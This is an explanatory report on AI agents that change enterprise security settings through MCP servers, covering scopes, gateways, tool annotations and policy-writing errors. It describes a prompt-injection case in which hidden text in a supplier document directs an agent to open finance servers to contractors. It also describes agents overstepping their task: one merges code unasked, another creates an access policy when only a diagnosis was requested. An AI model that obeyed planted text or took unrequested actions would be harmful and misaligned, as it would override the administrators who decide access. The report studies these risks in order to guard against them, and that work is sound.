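# AI agents as administrators of security settings: authority, review, attribution and audit trails

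## How AI agents come to administer security settings

An AI agent is software in which a language model takes a task described in plain language, then repeatedly chooses operations to run on other programs and receives the results until the task is complete. Several vendors of enterprise security products now let agents change the settings that control which files employees may upload, who may sign in and from what device, and which machines on a network can reach each other. People have long made such changes through web console forms or scripts, but an agent can make some of them from a one-sentence instruction. Agents usually connect to these products through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets AI applications discover and call tools offered by other software.

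### What a security administrator configures

Data loss prevention (DLP) deals with sensitive data leaving a company. Its basic unit is the DLP rule, which pairs a condition on content or destination with an action such as log, warn or block. In Mozilla's documentation for Firefox administrators, a rule has a name, an on/off value, the user actions it covers (pasting text, uploading or downloading a file, printing), the domains where it applies, a list of regular expressions to match against the content, and a type that sets the response, such as a warning. A regular expression is a compact notation for text patterns, in which `\d{4}` stands for any four digits. If one pattern in the list is invalid, Firefox drops the whole rule, and the administrator has to find the problem on the browser's policy error page.

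In Chrome Enterprise Premium, Google's paid security add-on for managed Chrome browsers, an administrator first creates a detector, which is a reusable regular expression, word list or list of web addresses, and then writes a rule whose condition refers to it. Glama's *Chrome Enterprise Premium MCP Server*, a directory entry that reproduces Google's README and tool descriptions, lists uploads, downloads, pasted text, printing and visits to an address as events that can trigger a rule. The rule can block, warn or "audit", which logs the event silently. According to Google's help page, these rules can scan up to 10 MB of text in a file, and an administrator should set up a connector before creating a rule. Connectors are the browser policies that turn on content checks, real-time address checks and event reporting.

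A conditional access policy works earlier, at sign-in, which it grants or refuses according to user, device, application and risk. Google's version, Context-Aware Access, uses "access levels", which combine conditions on identity, network address, region and device posture. Device posture is a device's security state, such as whether its disk is encrypted and how recent its operating system is. In Chrome, an extension called Endpoint Verification has to collect that information before a policy can use it, so an access level that requires an encrypted disk is of little use in a department where nobody has installed the extension.

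Administrators can also combine a DLP action with an access condition. One worked example on Google's help site blocks downloads for users who sign in from particular countries. According to the same page, a rule can apply to the whole organisation or to chosen organisational units (branches of the company's directory) and groups. If a unit and a group conflict over who is included, the group takes precedence. Changes can take up to 24 hours to take effect, though Google describes that as unusual, so administrators can't always see what a rule does immediately after saving it.

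### Consoles, programming interfaces and the case for agents

To create a DLP rule by hand in Google's Admin console, a person names the rule, chooses its scope, selects the browser events, adds a condition with three values, picks an action, sets the alert severity and recipients, reviews the rule and chooses its state. The steps on Google's help page are not hard, but each requires a screen or menu, and a company with many organisational units may repeat them many times.

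The forms sit on top of an application programming interface (API), a set of operations that other software can call directly. In *Bringing AI agents to Chrome Enterprise security management*, the post that launched its Chrome server, Google notes that the Admin console runs on such interfaces and calls the work "a natural fit for an AI agent" for that reason. NetBird, which sells private-network software, says that each tool it offers to agents matches one operation of its existing API and goes through the same permission checks. So the vendors have mostly made existing operations available to agents. The main change is that a language model now picks the operation and fills in the values.

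Their stated reason is that agents save labour. Google claims that a full posture review, or a DLP rollout across organisational units, can take dozens of manual steps. It also gives the example of a sales team that gets a security warning every time someone pastes into the customer database. In this example, the agent fetches the recent events, compares them with the active rules, finds the rule responsible and suggests a narrower condition, so the administrator doesn't have to match logs across several screens. This is a plausible use, though Google's footnote labels the screen images as simulated.

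MIND, a DLP vendor, offers its own set of agents and an MCP interface to them. Help Net Security's *MIND AI DLP Agents automate DLP classification, investigations and remediation* relays the company's claim that customers report an 80% reduction in the effort of running a DLP programme, half the investigation time per incident and "near-zero false positives". The announcement gives no baseline for these figures, so they are best read as advertising until someone publishes a comparison.

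### How the Model Context Protocol works

Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* dates the introduction of MCP to late 2024. The MCP client is the part of the AI application that sends requests, and the MCP server offers tools and carries out calls. A server may run on the administrator's computer, where the client starts it as a subprocess, or on the vendor's infrastructure behind a web address. Normally, Google's Chrome server runs locally and its Android server runs remotely.

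Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the specification, sets out the order of events. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally defines the parameters the tool accepts. The client passes this list to the model with the user's request. The model selects a tool and supplies values for the parameters, and the client sends them to the server as a `tools/call` request. The server then calls the product's API and presents a credential, usually an access token that stands for an administrator's sign-in. The server returns the API's reply to the client as a tool result, and the client passes it to the model, which may then select another tool.

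If a value is out of range or the product's API rejects the call, the MCP server reports an error in the tool result. The specification recommends that clients show such errors to the model so that it can correct the parameters and retry. A server can also request more input, such as a confirmation from the user, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. MCP tools are "model-controlled" by design. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that a human always be able to deny a call, and each client handles confirmation in its own way.

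The current revision of the protocol is dated 2026-07-28. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes it as the fifth release of the specification. On 11 November, two of the protocol's lead maintainers announced a target date of 30 March 2027 for the next release (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026).

The July revision made the protocol stateless. Previously, a client opened a connection with a handshake, and on web connections the server could assign a session identifier that the client repeated on every later request. The revision removed both, according to the release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities, and any copy of the server can answer it. The change was meant to help with scale, but it also affects administrators of security products in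 two ways. The protocol no longer supplies an identifier that links the calls of one agent session, meaning one continuous run of an agent. Web requests must now also state the method and the tool name in their headers, where a gateway (a service between clients and servers that can permit, block, label or log tool calls) can read them without opening the message. A server rejects a request whose headers and body do not match.

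### One request from sentence to rule

Suppose an administrator types "block uploads of credit card numbers" into an AI application connected to Google's Chrome server. Google's README suggests almost the same request as a first test. The sequence below follows Google's tool descriptions, but its names, identifiers and patterns are illustrative.

The client has already fetched the tool list, which has 27 entries in the copy at Glama. If nobody has signed in yet, the server opens Google's consent page in a browser, and the administrator grants a set of scopes, the named permissions that limit which interfaces the token can use. To determine where the rule should apply, the model then calls the tools that return the company's customer number and its organisational units. Google's description of the rule-creation tool also includes an instruction to fetch a reference document on rule syntax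 first, which the model does with another tool call.

The model next creates the detector by calling `create_regex_detector` with a display name and a pattern, perhaps `\b(?:\d[ -]?){13,19}\b`, which finds any run of 13 to 19 digits with or without spaces and hyphens. The server sends the detector to Google's Cloud Identity API and returns the resource name the API assigns. This pattern matches card numbers, but also long invoice or tracking numbers, because it doesn't test a card number's check digit. An employee who uploads a delivery list might therefore trigger the rule as often as one who uploads payment data.

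The rule itself needs a condition in Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for statements that come out true or false. Google's tool description gives `all_content.contains('secret')` as an example, which is true when the content includes that word. For a detector there is a function called `matches_detector`. The resulting tool call could look like this, with the standard request metadata left out:

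```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_chrome_dlp_rule",
    "arguments": {
      "displayName": "Card numbers in uploads",
      "orgUnitId": "EXAMPLE-UNIT",
      "triggers": ["FILE_UPLOAD"],
      "action": "BLOCK",
      "state": "INACTIVE",
      "contentCondition": "all_content.matches_detector('policies/EXAMPLE')"
    }
  }
}
```

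The rule is marked `INACTIVE` because Google does not let the tool create a blocking rule that takes effect immediately. The model can either save an inactive blocking rule for a person to enable later or create an active rule that only warns or logs. In both cases, the administrator asked for uploads to be blocked, but they are not blocked when the exchange ends. Whether the administrator notices this depends on how the model words its closing summary and how closely the administrator reads it. Google's published demonstration starts with a less specific request to protect card numbers, and the server responds by setting up a warning on file uploads across the whole organisation.

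Pkg Stats' *Chrome Enterprise Premium MCP Server*, which preserves the README of the earlier version 0.1.4, describes a check of each condition against Chrome's CEL grammar before submission. This will probably stop a malformed condition, but because the check covers only grammar, a well-formed condition that tests for the wrong thing will pass.

The user's six-word request specified only the action, the event and the kind of data. The tool accepts fourteen parameters and requires four: the display name, the triggers, the action and the organisational unit. A content condition is optional, and the rule is active by default if the model omits the state. The model or a default value determines which departments the rule covers, what pattern counts as a card number, what message an employee sees and whether the system keeps a copy of the offending content. A person using the console would have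 seen most of these choices as fields on a form.

Okta, whose products manage sign-in and identity, documents the same loop for its own server. A plain-language command passes through the client to the server, which authenticates and checks its permissions before calling the API. The model then turns the technical response into a sentence for the user.

### Prompt injection

The return path in this loop creates a weakness. A language model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results as text in a single context, and nothing in the text reliably marks which parts have authority. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them.

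For example, an employee forwards a supplier's document to the help desk because an upload has failed. The document contains an instruction, in white type that is invisible on the page, for any AI system to open network access from the contractors' group to the finance servers. An administrator asks an agent to look into the ticket, and the agent reads the document. If the agent also has a tool for creating access policies, it may call that tool with a valid credential, and the supplier, or whoever tampered with the document, would have changed the access settings without needing an account.

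In its README, Google warns that an attacker who plants text in mail, documents, web pages or tickets can take over the connected client and run the Chrome tools without the administrator's consent, and that the tools for creating, updating and enabling things affect the whole company. It advises connecting the server only to trusted clients and trusted data, and treating every document, message and web page as untrusted. This advice is sound but hard to follow. In the launch post, Google also proposes agents that combine Chrome data with signals from log-collection systems and device-management tools. Security logs are full of text that outsiders can influence, such as web addresses and file names, so an agent that may read only trusted data can't do much investigating.

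### What products allow in late 2026

The damage a hijacked or mistaken agent can do depends first on whether it can change settings. Google took a cautious approach with the MCP server for its Android Management API, an interface for managing fleets of phones and tablets. Bayton's *What is the AMAPI MCP server?*, from an Android-management documentation site, dates the server's introduction to early 2026 and describes the read-only first release as a deliberate choice that lets companies experiment without risking unintended changes. Google's current instructions, *Use the Android Management API MCP server*, still require only two permissions, to fetch an enterprise record and to list devices, and every sample prompt is a query.

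NetBird's documentation, updated on 12 November 2026, lists tools that create, update and delete access policies, groups and users. The person signing in can choose read-only access, and on self-hosted installations the server stays off until an administrator turns it on.

The other two vendors are less clear about what agents can change. Okta specifies that agents can create, update and delete users and groups, but its overview uses only the word "manage" for authentication and device-assurance policies. Zscaler, a cloud security vendor, announced its server as a preview for development, testing and evaluation. In the announcement, Zscaler promises the ability to "query and manage" policies across its products, but nearly all its sample requests ask the agent to list, show or retrieve something.

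| Product | Read | Create | Change | Delete | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android Management API | Devices, policies, apps | No | No | No | Introduced early 2026 |
| Chrome Enterprise Premium | Rules, detectors, connectors, activity logs | DLP rules and detectors | Connectors not yet configured; forced extension installs | No | Reference implementation, not an officially supported product |
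| Okta | Users, groups, apps, logs | Users, groups, apps | Users, groups, apps; policies under "manage" | Users, groups | Open-source and managed versions |
| Zscaler | Devices, firewall rules, access policies | "Manage", not itemised | "Manage", not itemised | "Manage", not itemised | Announced as a preview |
| NetBird | Includes policies, users, peers, account settings | Includes policies, groups, users | Includes policies, groups, users, account settings | Includes policies, groups, users | Cloud and self-hosted |

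The tools available to an agent in the Chrome row depend on the version. Google's README warns that an agent can "create and modify" DLP rules, but the tools it lists can only read and create them, and one tool description says the agent cannot modify or delete a rule. Version 0.1.4 did have tools for deleting rules and detectors, according to the copy at Pkg Stats, but they were off by default behind an experimental setting. Google's installation instructions have the client run the latest version, so a restart could give an agent the ability to delete rules without any change to the company's own configuration.

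## What authority an agent receives and where it is limited

An agent's authority over a security product comes entirely from the credential it sends with each call. The product accepts or refuses the call according to that credential's permissions. The usual rule for issuing credentials is least privilege, which means that a person or program should hold only the permissions its task needs. This rule is harder to follow for an agent than for a script, because a script's author knows which operations it will run, while an agent chooses its operations as it works.

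### Five places to set a limit

An agent's authority can't exceed the administrator's role, which is the set of permissions the product attaches to that person's account. The scopes on the access token can only narrow that authority. If someone with the highest role signs in and grants only read scopes, the token can't change a setting. The product's API checks both the role and the scopes, so both limits apply however a call reaches it.

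The tool list and the gateway cover less ground. An MCP server without a deletion tool gives the model no way to delete anything through that server, and a gateway can refuse a call on its way there. Neither has any effect on a program that obtains the token and calls the product's API directly. If ∩ stands for "permitted by both", an agent's authority comes out differently in the two cases:

- Through the MCP server: role ∩ scopes ∩ tool list ∩ gateway rules
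- With the token alone: role ∩ scopes

Companies also write limits into the model's instructions, for example "never touch the finance department's rules". Such an instruction makes a bad call less likely, but no software blocks the call if the model makes it anyway. Google's Chrome server contains several instructions of this type. The description of its sign-in tool, in the copy at Glama, requires the model to warn the user and ask for confirmation before a browser tab opens (it "MUST" do so), but the server doesn't check that this happens. Google evidently expects that a model can lose track of its rules during a session, because the server also includes a prompt, `cep:expert`, that an administrator can use to put the rules back into the conversation if the agent "loses context". The tool itself enforces the ban on active blocking rules by rejecting the call, regardless of the model's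 instructions or context.

When Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, gave its employees' agents permission to make changes, it couldn't rely on skills (packaged instructions for an agent) or confirmation prompts in the client to limit them. *WriteGuard*, by Roe-Meschke and Johnson, explains that both behave differently from one client to another and that users can turn them off.

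### Google's Chrome server

Google requires the Super Admin role, the highest in a company's Workspace account, for the server's DLP features and for a full diagnostic run. A delegated role with Chrome management permissions is enough for the other tools. A person creating the same kind of DLP rule by hand in the Admin console needs only a delegated administrator role with the right privileges, according to Google's help page. The server's README for version 0.1.4, preserved at Pkg Stats, also listed a delegated administrator role with Chrome and DLP permissions as sufficient.

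The stricter requirement probably comes from the programming interface. According to Tax Heal's *Introducing the Workspace Policy API mutate endpoints for DLP*, a repost of a Google announcement, only a super admin can use the interface to create, update and delete DLP rules. If so, a company that moves a DLP task from the console to an agent has to run it with the highest admin role instead of a delegated one. Google recommends in the README a "dedicated, least-privilege admin account" for experiments, but for DLP work that account would have to be a super admin.

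Much of the limit on the agent's authority therefore comes from the scopes. The server requests eleven at sign-in. Two identify the administrator, and five with names ending in `readonly` cover browser reports, browser profiles, activity logs, organisational units and the customer number. None of the eleven is for mail or for managing user accounts, so a token from this server shouldn't be able to reset a colleague's password, even though the Super Admin who granted it can. The other four scopes are worth comparing with the tools that use them.

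| Scope | Google's stated use | What the listed tools do |
|---|---|---|
| `cloud-identity.policies` | Create, read, update and delete DLP rules and detectors | Create and read them |
| `chrome.management.policy` | Read and write connector and extension policies | Read them, switch on unconfigured connectors, force-install one extension |
| `service.management` | Check and enable Google Cloud APIs | The same |
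| `apps.licensing` | Check subscriptions and user licences | The same |

In the first two rows, the token permits actions that the tools don't offer. An agent that works only through the server can't delete a DLP rule, but a program holding the same token could send the deletion request directly to Google.

Version 0.1.4 shows how weak this separation can be. An environment variable, `EXPERIMENT_DELETE_TOOL_ENABLED`, turned on its deletion tools, and environment variables for a local server are set in the client's settings file. Anyone who could edit that file, including a coding agent with write access to the administrator's home folder, could therefore enable deletion. The sign-in command requested the same scopes whether the variable was on or off, so leaving it off kept the deletion tools from the model without limiting what the token could do. That version also requested `cloud-platform`,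 a general scope for Google Cloud, only to check and enable APIs. The current version requests `service.management` instead, which lets it do the same job with a much less powerful token.

The connector tool can turn on a connector that nobody has configured, but it can't change one that is already configured. An administrator has to do that in the Admin console. This limit is sensible because it prevents a hijacked agent from using the tool to turn off file scanning that the company already relies on.

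The rule-creating tools are also additive, but an agent could apparently use one to create an active rule that silently records what people paste into web pages and keeps a copy. The parameters include an option to save the content that triggered a rule, and an "audit" rule gives employees no notice. Another tool creates a "starter pack" of three rules in a single call. These rules log visits to generative AI sites, put watermarks on Gmail, Salesforce and Zendesk, and warn people who paste text into AI sites other than Gemini. Both tools take an organisational unit as a parameter, and the top unit covers everyone, which is why the README warns about company-wide effects.

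### NetBird and Okta

NetBird limits an agent almost entirely by the administrator's role, because its tools go through the permission checks and rate limits of its ordinary API. If an administrator can delete an access policy, so can the agent, unless the administrator chose read-only access at sign-in. This arrangement is easy to understand because nobody has to work out how separate agent permissions interact with the normal ones.

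But some of NetBird's tools create new authority. `create_setup_key` makes a key that lets machines join the private network, and `create_user` adds an account. If an agent misuses either, ending its session doesn't undo the damage, because the key or account exists independently of the token the agent used to create it. An administrator who revokes a suspect agent's access would also have to look for anything it created.

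The read-only choice is useful, but the person signing in makes it, so a company that wants all its agents to be read-only has to get every administrator to choose correctly. Buildkite, whose service builds and tests software, offers the same choice and gives read-only connections no tools that make changes. Connections that people authorised before the option existed keep their original access until someone reconnects. A new company policy of read-only access would therefore not affect agents already running with full access, which are the ones an administrator is most likely to have forgotten.

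According to Okta, its open-source server registers only the tools that match the scopes granted to the company's Okta admin app when it signs in, and checks the scopes again immediately before each API call. The filtering hides operations the model can't use, and the later check matters if a client calls an unlisted tool by name. Unlike in Google's arrangement, withdrawing a scope from an Okta agent removes both the tool and the token's ability to perform the operation.

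Scopes can limit an agent only as finely as the provider defines them. Google has one scope for creating, reading, updating and deleting DLP rules, so a company can't use it to let an agent create rules but not delete them. To do that, the company has to limit the agent's tools, either in the server or in front of it.

### Gateways and WriteGuard's risk tiers

Cloudflare's employees reach 27 internal MCP servers, up from 13 in April, through a single gateway that the company calls a portal. All the servers were read-only at first. When staff asked for tools that could take actions, Cloudflare added WriteGuard, a shared layer that applies rules to each tool without changing the underlying server. Roe-Meschke and Johnson write that every tool has a risk tier, an enabled or disabled state, and a setting for the labels that identify an agent's work.

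There are four tiers. Cloudflare's examples come from software development and office tools, and the last column adds illustrations from security administration.

| Tier | Cloudflare's examples | Illustration for security settings |
|---|---|---|
| Read Only | Search issues, view a proposed code change | List DLP rules |
| Minimal Impact | Add a reaction, mark a notification as read | Mark an alert as seen |
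| Contained Write | Add a comment, update an issue field | Create a detector that no rule uses yet |
| Critical | Merge code, trigger a deployment, bulk-delete records | Delete an access policy |

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to help review a proposed code change, and the agent also calls `merge_mr`, the tool that merges the change into the main code. At Cloudflare a merge typically starts a deployment, so the company has put this tool in the Critical tier and disabled it. WriteGuard checks the tool's configuration before the server runs the code that would carry out the merge. Because the tool is disabled, WriteGuard blocks the call and records the attempt, and the code-hosting system never receives a request. The call is blocked regardless of how the model justified it or whether hidden text in the code prompted it.

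The tier and the on/off state are separate settings, and the post is a little unclear about how they relate. It says that tiers help determine whether a call may proceed, but in the merge example Cloudflare also had to disable the tool. A company that copies the scheme should check whether the "Critical" tier blocks a call by itself.

A more serious limitation is that the tier is set for each tool, regardless of what a particular call contains or how many calls came before it. The WriteGuard post opens with an imagined incident in which an engineer's background agent closes thousands of tickets between noon and 4 p.m. Closing a ticket appears to count as updating an issue field, which Cloudflare lists as a Contained Write. WriteGuard would presumably have let every call through, though its labels and logs would have shortened the half hour that people spent looking for the responsible session.

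NetBird's `update_policy` has the same problem, because an agent could use it to correct a spelling mistake in a policy's description or to open a server to the whole company. Either the tool must be assigned the tier of its most dangerous use, which makes trivial edits tedious, or another check must examine the parameters. Google's rule-creation tool takes the second approach by checking the combination of action and state.

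*MCP Gateway Public Beta* (2026), from the API gateway vendor Zuplo, describes a simpler control, an allowlist that filters tools. The client sees only permitted tools, and the gateway blocks direct calls to hidden ones before they reach the server. An administrator can select tools one by one or pass through the server's whole catalogue. For security products, selecting them individually is much safer. If an update brought deletion tools back to the Chrome server, a gateway with a hand-picked list would withhold them until someone allowed them, whereas pass-through mode would make them available automatically.

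A gateway can't inspect the Chrome server's tool calls when the server runs locally, as it normally does, because the calls don't cross a network. A company that wants to use a gateway has to host the server centrally, which Google's README allows, and make sure administrators don't also install their own copies.

### Tool annotations

A client that has to decide whether to interrupt its user needs some idea of what each tool does. Since the protocol's revision of March 2025, MCP servers have been able to attach annotations to their tools for this purpose. A post on the protocol's blog by Model Context Protocol (2026) sets out the four that describe behaviour:

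- `readOnlyHint`: whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged. The default is false.
- `destructiveHint`: whether a change may destroy something, as opposed to adding to it. The default is true.
- `idempotentHint`: whether a client can safely repeat the call with the same arguments. The default is false.
- `openWorldHint`: whether the tool deals with outside entities, whose content may be untrustworthy. The default is true.

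A client that follows the defaults treats a tool without annotations as potentially destructive. Many servers provide no annotations. Glama repeatedly notes in its reviews of individual tools on the Chrome server that annotations are missing. Without them, a client has no formal way to distinguish `get_connector_policy`, which only reads, from `create_chrome_dlp_rule`. The client can ask the user about both or guess from the names.

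An annotation is a server's description of its own tool, and it does not affect how the tool's code runs. A server could label a tool read-only and use it to delete files. If the client skipped its confirmation dialog because of the label, the user would see no warning. With a read-only scope, by contrast, the product's API rejects the write even if the server, the client and the model all attempt it.

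The protocol's designers knew about this weakness from the start. During review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The designers settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. In their post, the maintainers write that annotations "aren't enforcement" and direct anyone who needs a guarantee to network controls or sandboxing.

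Even accurate annotations are a poor fit for access settings. Creating a NetBird policy that lets a contractors' group reach the finance servers adds an object and deletes nothing, so the MCP server could accurately set `destructiveHint` to false, and a client might then show no warning. In access control, the dangerous change is often one that adds a permission, so the distinction between destructive and additive changes is less useful than it is for files, where the usual fear is losing something.

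Annotations can still be useful where one company runs both the servers and the gateway, because the gateway can use them as one input when enforcing a rule such as "no destructive tools without approval". Uptake has been patchy so far. According to the same post, no MCP client lets users filter tools by annotation, and about 17% of users enable the nearest equivalent in production, GitHub's read-only mode. Five proposals for new annotations were open in March 2026. One open question for a working group on annotations is how they should interact with "trust, security, and human-in-the-loop requirements", according to Model Context Protocol.

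### "The agent can do only what its user can do"

Vendors often answer worries about agents by pointing to the user's own permissions. Genea, which sells systems that control doors in buildings, released an MCP server and promised that the AI would never have more control than the person using it. The server inherits each user's permissions and checks them on every request, so the company says there is "no second permission system to manage" (Help Net Security, *Genea brings AI agents to access control with role-based permissions*, 2026). This is a fair description of the most an agent can do, and the limit is useful because an employee who can't unlock the loading dock can't get an agent to unlock it either.

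Genea's own design suggests that the agent adds some risk, since the server is off by default and waits for confirmation before it deletes a user or revokes access. People sometimes conclude that the agent adds no risk, but that conclusion requires several further premises, most of which are weak.

An agent often uses the user's credential, but Okta's MCP server can also sign in with a cryptographic key and no user present, and Google's can run under a service account, an identity that belongs to software. In these cases, the agent's authority is limited by what the company granted the server. If several employees share that server, it becomes a "confused deputy", a program that a less privileged caller can induce to use its greater authority. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, warns that this happens when tool servers act with their own credentials for many callers. It advises checking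 ownership against the caller's identity on every call, giving the server's token access only to what its tools need, and separating write paths from read paths. Without such checks, a help-desk trainee could use the agent to make a change that the console would block.

A permission can also pose more risk when an agent holds it than when a person does. Administrators hold many permissions that they rarely use. Someone may have the Super Admin role for emergencies and spend most days reading reports. Habit, the job description and the bother of finding the right menu all help keep that person from deleting policies. None of this restrains a model, for which `delete_policy` is as easy to call as `list_policies`. Cloudflare's merge example illustrates the problem, because the engineer had the right to merge but hadn't asked for a merge.

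The argument also measures potential harm only by which operations are possible, not by how fast they happen. A person who adds a faulty DLP rule to one department after another may hear complaints from the first before reaching the tenth. An agent can add the rule to every department in minutes. Google says a change can take up to 24 hours to take effect, so the agent may finish before anyone sees what the first rule does. NetBird's rate limits apply to agents, but they are unlikely to slow an agent to human speed because they are the limits of its ordinary API, which also has to serve scripts.

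Finally, an agent's credential may reach interfaces that its tool list omits. People tend to judge what an agent can do from that list, so it can give them false reassurance, even though a stolen token still can't exceed the user's permissions. In *Secure Practices for Using MCP Servers*, Budde (2026) notes that MCP setup guides commonly put API keys in a plain-text settings file, and that every MCP tool on the computer runs with the user's permissions and can read the other tools' keys. Budde is an engineer at OneLogin, which sells its own identity products and MCP server, but anyone can check the point by opening the file. Version 0.1.4 of the Chrome server had a similar exposure, because its sign-in left a credential with all the scopes in a file under the administrator's home folder.

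Cloudflare decided against giving agents their own accounts with fewer permissions. Roe-Meschke and Johnson explain that separate accounts would create a second set of permissions to manage and obscure which person is responsible for an agent. The first objection has some force, because somebody would have to update two accounts whenever an employee changed teams, and a neglected agent account tends to keep permissions that nobody remembers granting.

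But WriteGuard also creates permissions to manage, because someone at Cloudflare has to choose a tier and a state for every tool on 27 servers and revise them as the tools change. This set of permissions is probably smaller, since it has an entry for each tool rather than for each employee's agent. The better reading of Cloudflare's choice is that the user's permissions should be the upper limit on what an agent can do, and that the company found it easier to set further limits on tools than on accounts.

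Using a separate account takes less work in other products than Cloudflare's objection implies. *OAuth for MCP clients*, from the search and security-analytics software company Elastic, suggests authorising the connection as a secondary user with limited permissions, so that the agent has that user's access instead of the administrator's. A team could share one such user for read-only investigation, but it would then need another way to tell whose agent did what. Budde recommends separate credentials for each job, such as read-only access for a tool that looks up users, and user management without super-admin rights for one that creates accounts.

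Neither suggestion helps much with DLP rules on Google's server, because the secondary account would have to be a Super Admin and the scope that lets it create a rule also lets it delete one. A company can still keep the tool list short and the token away from other programs. Alternatively, it can let the agent read and propose rules while a delegated administrator creates them in the console.

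## How agent-made security changes go wrong

An agent can stay within its permissions and still leave a company with the wrong setting. It may misread the request, or write a rule that the product accepts but that does something other than what was intended. It may also go beyond its task to reach a goal, or follow instructions that an outsider planted in material it read. Any of these can produce the same faulty setting, such as an access policy that admits too many people, but they need different remedies. For example, wording the request more carefully prevents misreadings but does not stop the agent from following planted instructions.

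### Misread requests

Suppose an administrator types "only encrypted laptops for payroll". In many companies "payroll" is both a department and an application. The agent takes it to mean the department and applies the encryption requirement to that organisational unit. Payroll staff now need an encrypted disk to sign in to anything, while a sales manager can still open the payroll application from an unencrypted laptop at home. The agent's summary, "Encryption is now required for Payroll", is accurate, and an administrator who skims it will probably be satisfied.

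Agents misread some requests because they lack information about the company. *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (2025) describes a system that writes access control lists, which specify the traffic that a network's routers permit or refuse. A language model can easily identify "OpenAI" as the source named in a request, but it doesn't have the network addresses that OpenAI's services use or the router interfaces that lead to them. The system therefore gives the model a table that maps names to current addresses. Being able to list a company's groups and organisational units helps an agent in a similar way, but it doesn't settle which of two matches the administrator meant.

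Ambiguity also accounts for many of the errors in *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025), which tested a multi-stage system that turns requests such as "Allow WebServer to reach DB on TCP 5432 during business hours" into commands for a Palo Alto Networks firewall. About 85% of the results matched the expected answer exactly, and the paper attributes most of the failures to subtle ambiguities in the requests or unusual cases in the firewall's syntax. The researchers wrote the test cases by hand, and requests that administrators type in a hurry are probably vaguer.

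### Rules that are valid but wrong

An agent can understand a request perfectly well and still write the wrong rule. Take the instruction "contractors must not read payroll records", and suppose the agent has to express it in Rego. This is the policy language of Open Policy Agent, a program that other software consults for access decisions. The agent might write only this line:

```rego
default allow := false
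```

The line refuses any request that no other rule allows. If another rule lets all staff read payroll records, and the directory counts contractors as staff, contractors can still read them. The administrator needed a rule that refuses them explicitly:

```rego
deny if {
  input.subject.role == "contractor"
  input.resource.type == "payroll_record"
}
```

Both versions compile. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude omitted the explicit refusal or got it wrong in five of eight such rules when asked for the code in a single prompt.

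The full experiment used 372 access statements in plain English. A rule counted as correct if it compiled, passed a style checker, allowed a request that it should allow and refused one that it should refuse. With the single prompt, 57 statements (15.3%) led to a correct rule. In 295 of the 315 failures, the model returned no usable code. The researchers also built a staged system that extracts the decision, subject, action, resource and conditions, checks them against the organisation's vocabulary, generates the rule and sends any errors back to the model for correction. This system produced 187 correct rules (50.3%).

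Of the 77 statements that both methods attempted, the single prompt got 74.0% right and the staged system got 90.9% right. All 77 rules from the single prompt compiled, so a compiler would not have caught any of the omissions below.

| What the statement required | Single prompt | Staged system |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that actively refuses the action | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| A condition that the user owns the record | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
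| A condition on the record's status, such as "pending" | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

These samples are very small, and the 50.3% is hard to interpret. The staged system rejected 166 statements because it found no clear subject, action or resource in them. The study counts these rejections as failures, although declining to guess is often the best response when the output is a security setting. But the system derives its tests from the same extracted elements as its rules, so if it misreads a statement, it can produce a wrong rule and a test that the rule passes. The researchers list separate test generation as future work.

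In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked each model to explain an Amazon Web Services (AWS) access policy and then, in a fresh context, to rebuild the policy from that explanation. Each model therefore worked from its own wording rather than an administrator's. Software checked whether the original and the copy would allow exactly the same requests. The test set had 587 policies, most of them variations on 41 from user forums.

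Among reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, the share of rebuilt policies that were equivalent to the originals ranged from 36.0% to 93.7%. Grok 3 did best, and Claude was a weak outlier. For models without such reasoning, the range was 15.4% to 45.8%. Yet the reasoning models' explanations of the rebuilt policies closely resembled their first explanations, with similarity scores between 90.7% and 96.0%. An administrator who asks an agent to explain the policy it has just saved may therefore get a reassuring answer even if the policy is wrong.

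The same models also predicted whether a policy would allow or refuse each of 20 requests, half of which it allowed. The reasoning models were right between 59.1% and 67.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. These scores give little reason to trust an agent that says a policy keeps contractors out.

Vatsa and colleagues give two examples of how a rule can grant more access than was requested. A model asked to let developers read project files might allow everything whose name starts with `project-` instead of only the contents of `project-data/`. A model asked for access to the storage for logs and backups might include any bucket with "log" or "backup" in its name. Both rules would pass a quick test on the files the administrator had in mind.

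None of these studies tested an agent in an administrator's console. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer by giving 12 infrastructure-management tasks to 18 combinations of agent and model, each of which attempted every task three times. The best combination completed 28 of its 36 attempts (77.8%) perfectly, and mean scores across the combinations ranged from 45.5% to 89.2%. Because the tasks concern infrastructure in general, the results are better evidence of reliability over several steps than of how well agents handle DLP or access rules.

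The percentages are a weak forecast for administrative agents in late 2026, because newer models probably do better than Grok 3. An agent that creates a rule through an MCP server also fills in named parameters instead of writing a whole policy in code. But a well-formed condition that covers the wrong files still gets through, so such mistakes are likely to persist even as the error rates fall.

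### Actions beyond the task

Suppose an employee can't reach a server, and an administrator asks an agent with NetBird's policy tools to find out why. The agent finds that no access policy connects the employee's group to the server, so it creates one. The connection now works, and the help desk closes the ticket. But the administrator asked only for a diagnosis, and somebody may have left the group out on purpose. Although the agent understood the problem and wrote a correct policy, it was wrong to create it, because that decision belonged to someone else.

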